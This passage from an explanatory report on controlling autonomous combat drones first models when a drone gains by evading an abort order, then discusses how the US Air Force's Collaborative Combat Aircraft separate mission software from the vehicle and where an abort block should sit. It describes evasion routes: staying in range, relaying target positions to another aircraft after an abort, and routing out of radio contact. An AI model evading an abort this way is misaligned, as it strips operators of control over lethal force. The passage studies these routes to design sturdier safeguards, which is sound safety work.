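which gives V ≈ 9.1. The drone now does slightly better by staying in range. The advantage disappears if it has fuel for only one attack or if leaving range costs it less than about 0.9, but a designer can reduce the incentive to evade an abort simply by making obedience less costly.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. It is buying their mission software separately from the aircraft, an Air Force official said in August 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines the interfaces between the software and the aircraft.

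By February 2026 the Air Force had integrated RTX Collins software with General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI software with Anduril's YFQ-44, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026). The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes the flight tests as semi-autonomous and presents separating the software from the aircraft mainly as a way to increase competition and innovation. The Aviationist reports that Anduril has flown the YFQ-44 with an inert air-to-air missile.

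Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* distinguishes mission autonomy from flight autonomy. Broadly, mission autonomy decides what the aircraft should do, and flight autonomy controls how it flies. The aircraft manufacturers are responsible for integrating both.

This separation could make an abort order more reliable, but it doesn't determine which side carries the order out. If the order goes to the mission software, each supplier has to make its own software carry it out, and testers have to check this after every update. If the order goes to the vehicle's side of the interface, a single component can block weapon release whichever company wrote the mission software. ACE used a similar arrangement, in which engineers changed the agents but not the safety trips. Sending the order to the vehicle's side would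 also help the Air Force meet the rule in Directive 3000.09 that software changes must not degrade critical safety features.

Even with a block on the vehicle's side, mission software could still help an attack after an abort order by sending the target's position to another aircraft. The vehicle might treat this message as ordinary data, so the interface would have to label such messages as part of an attack for the block to stop them. Mission software that chooses the route also influences whether the aircraft stays in radio contact, so the vehicle's side would need to check for a live link before allowing a weapon release.
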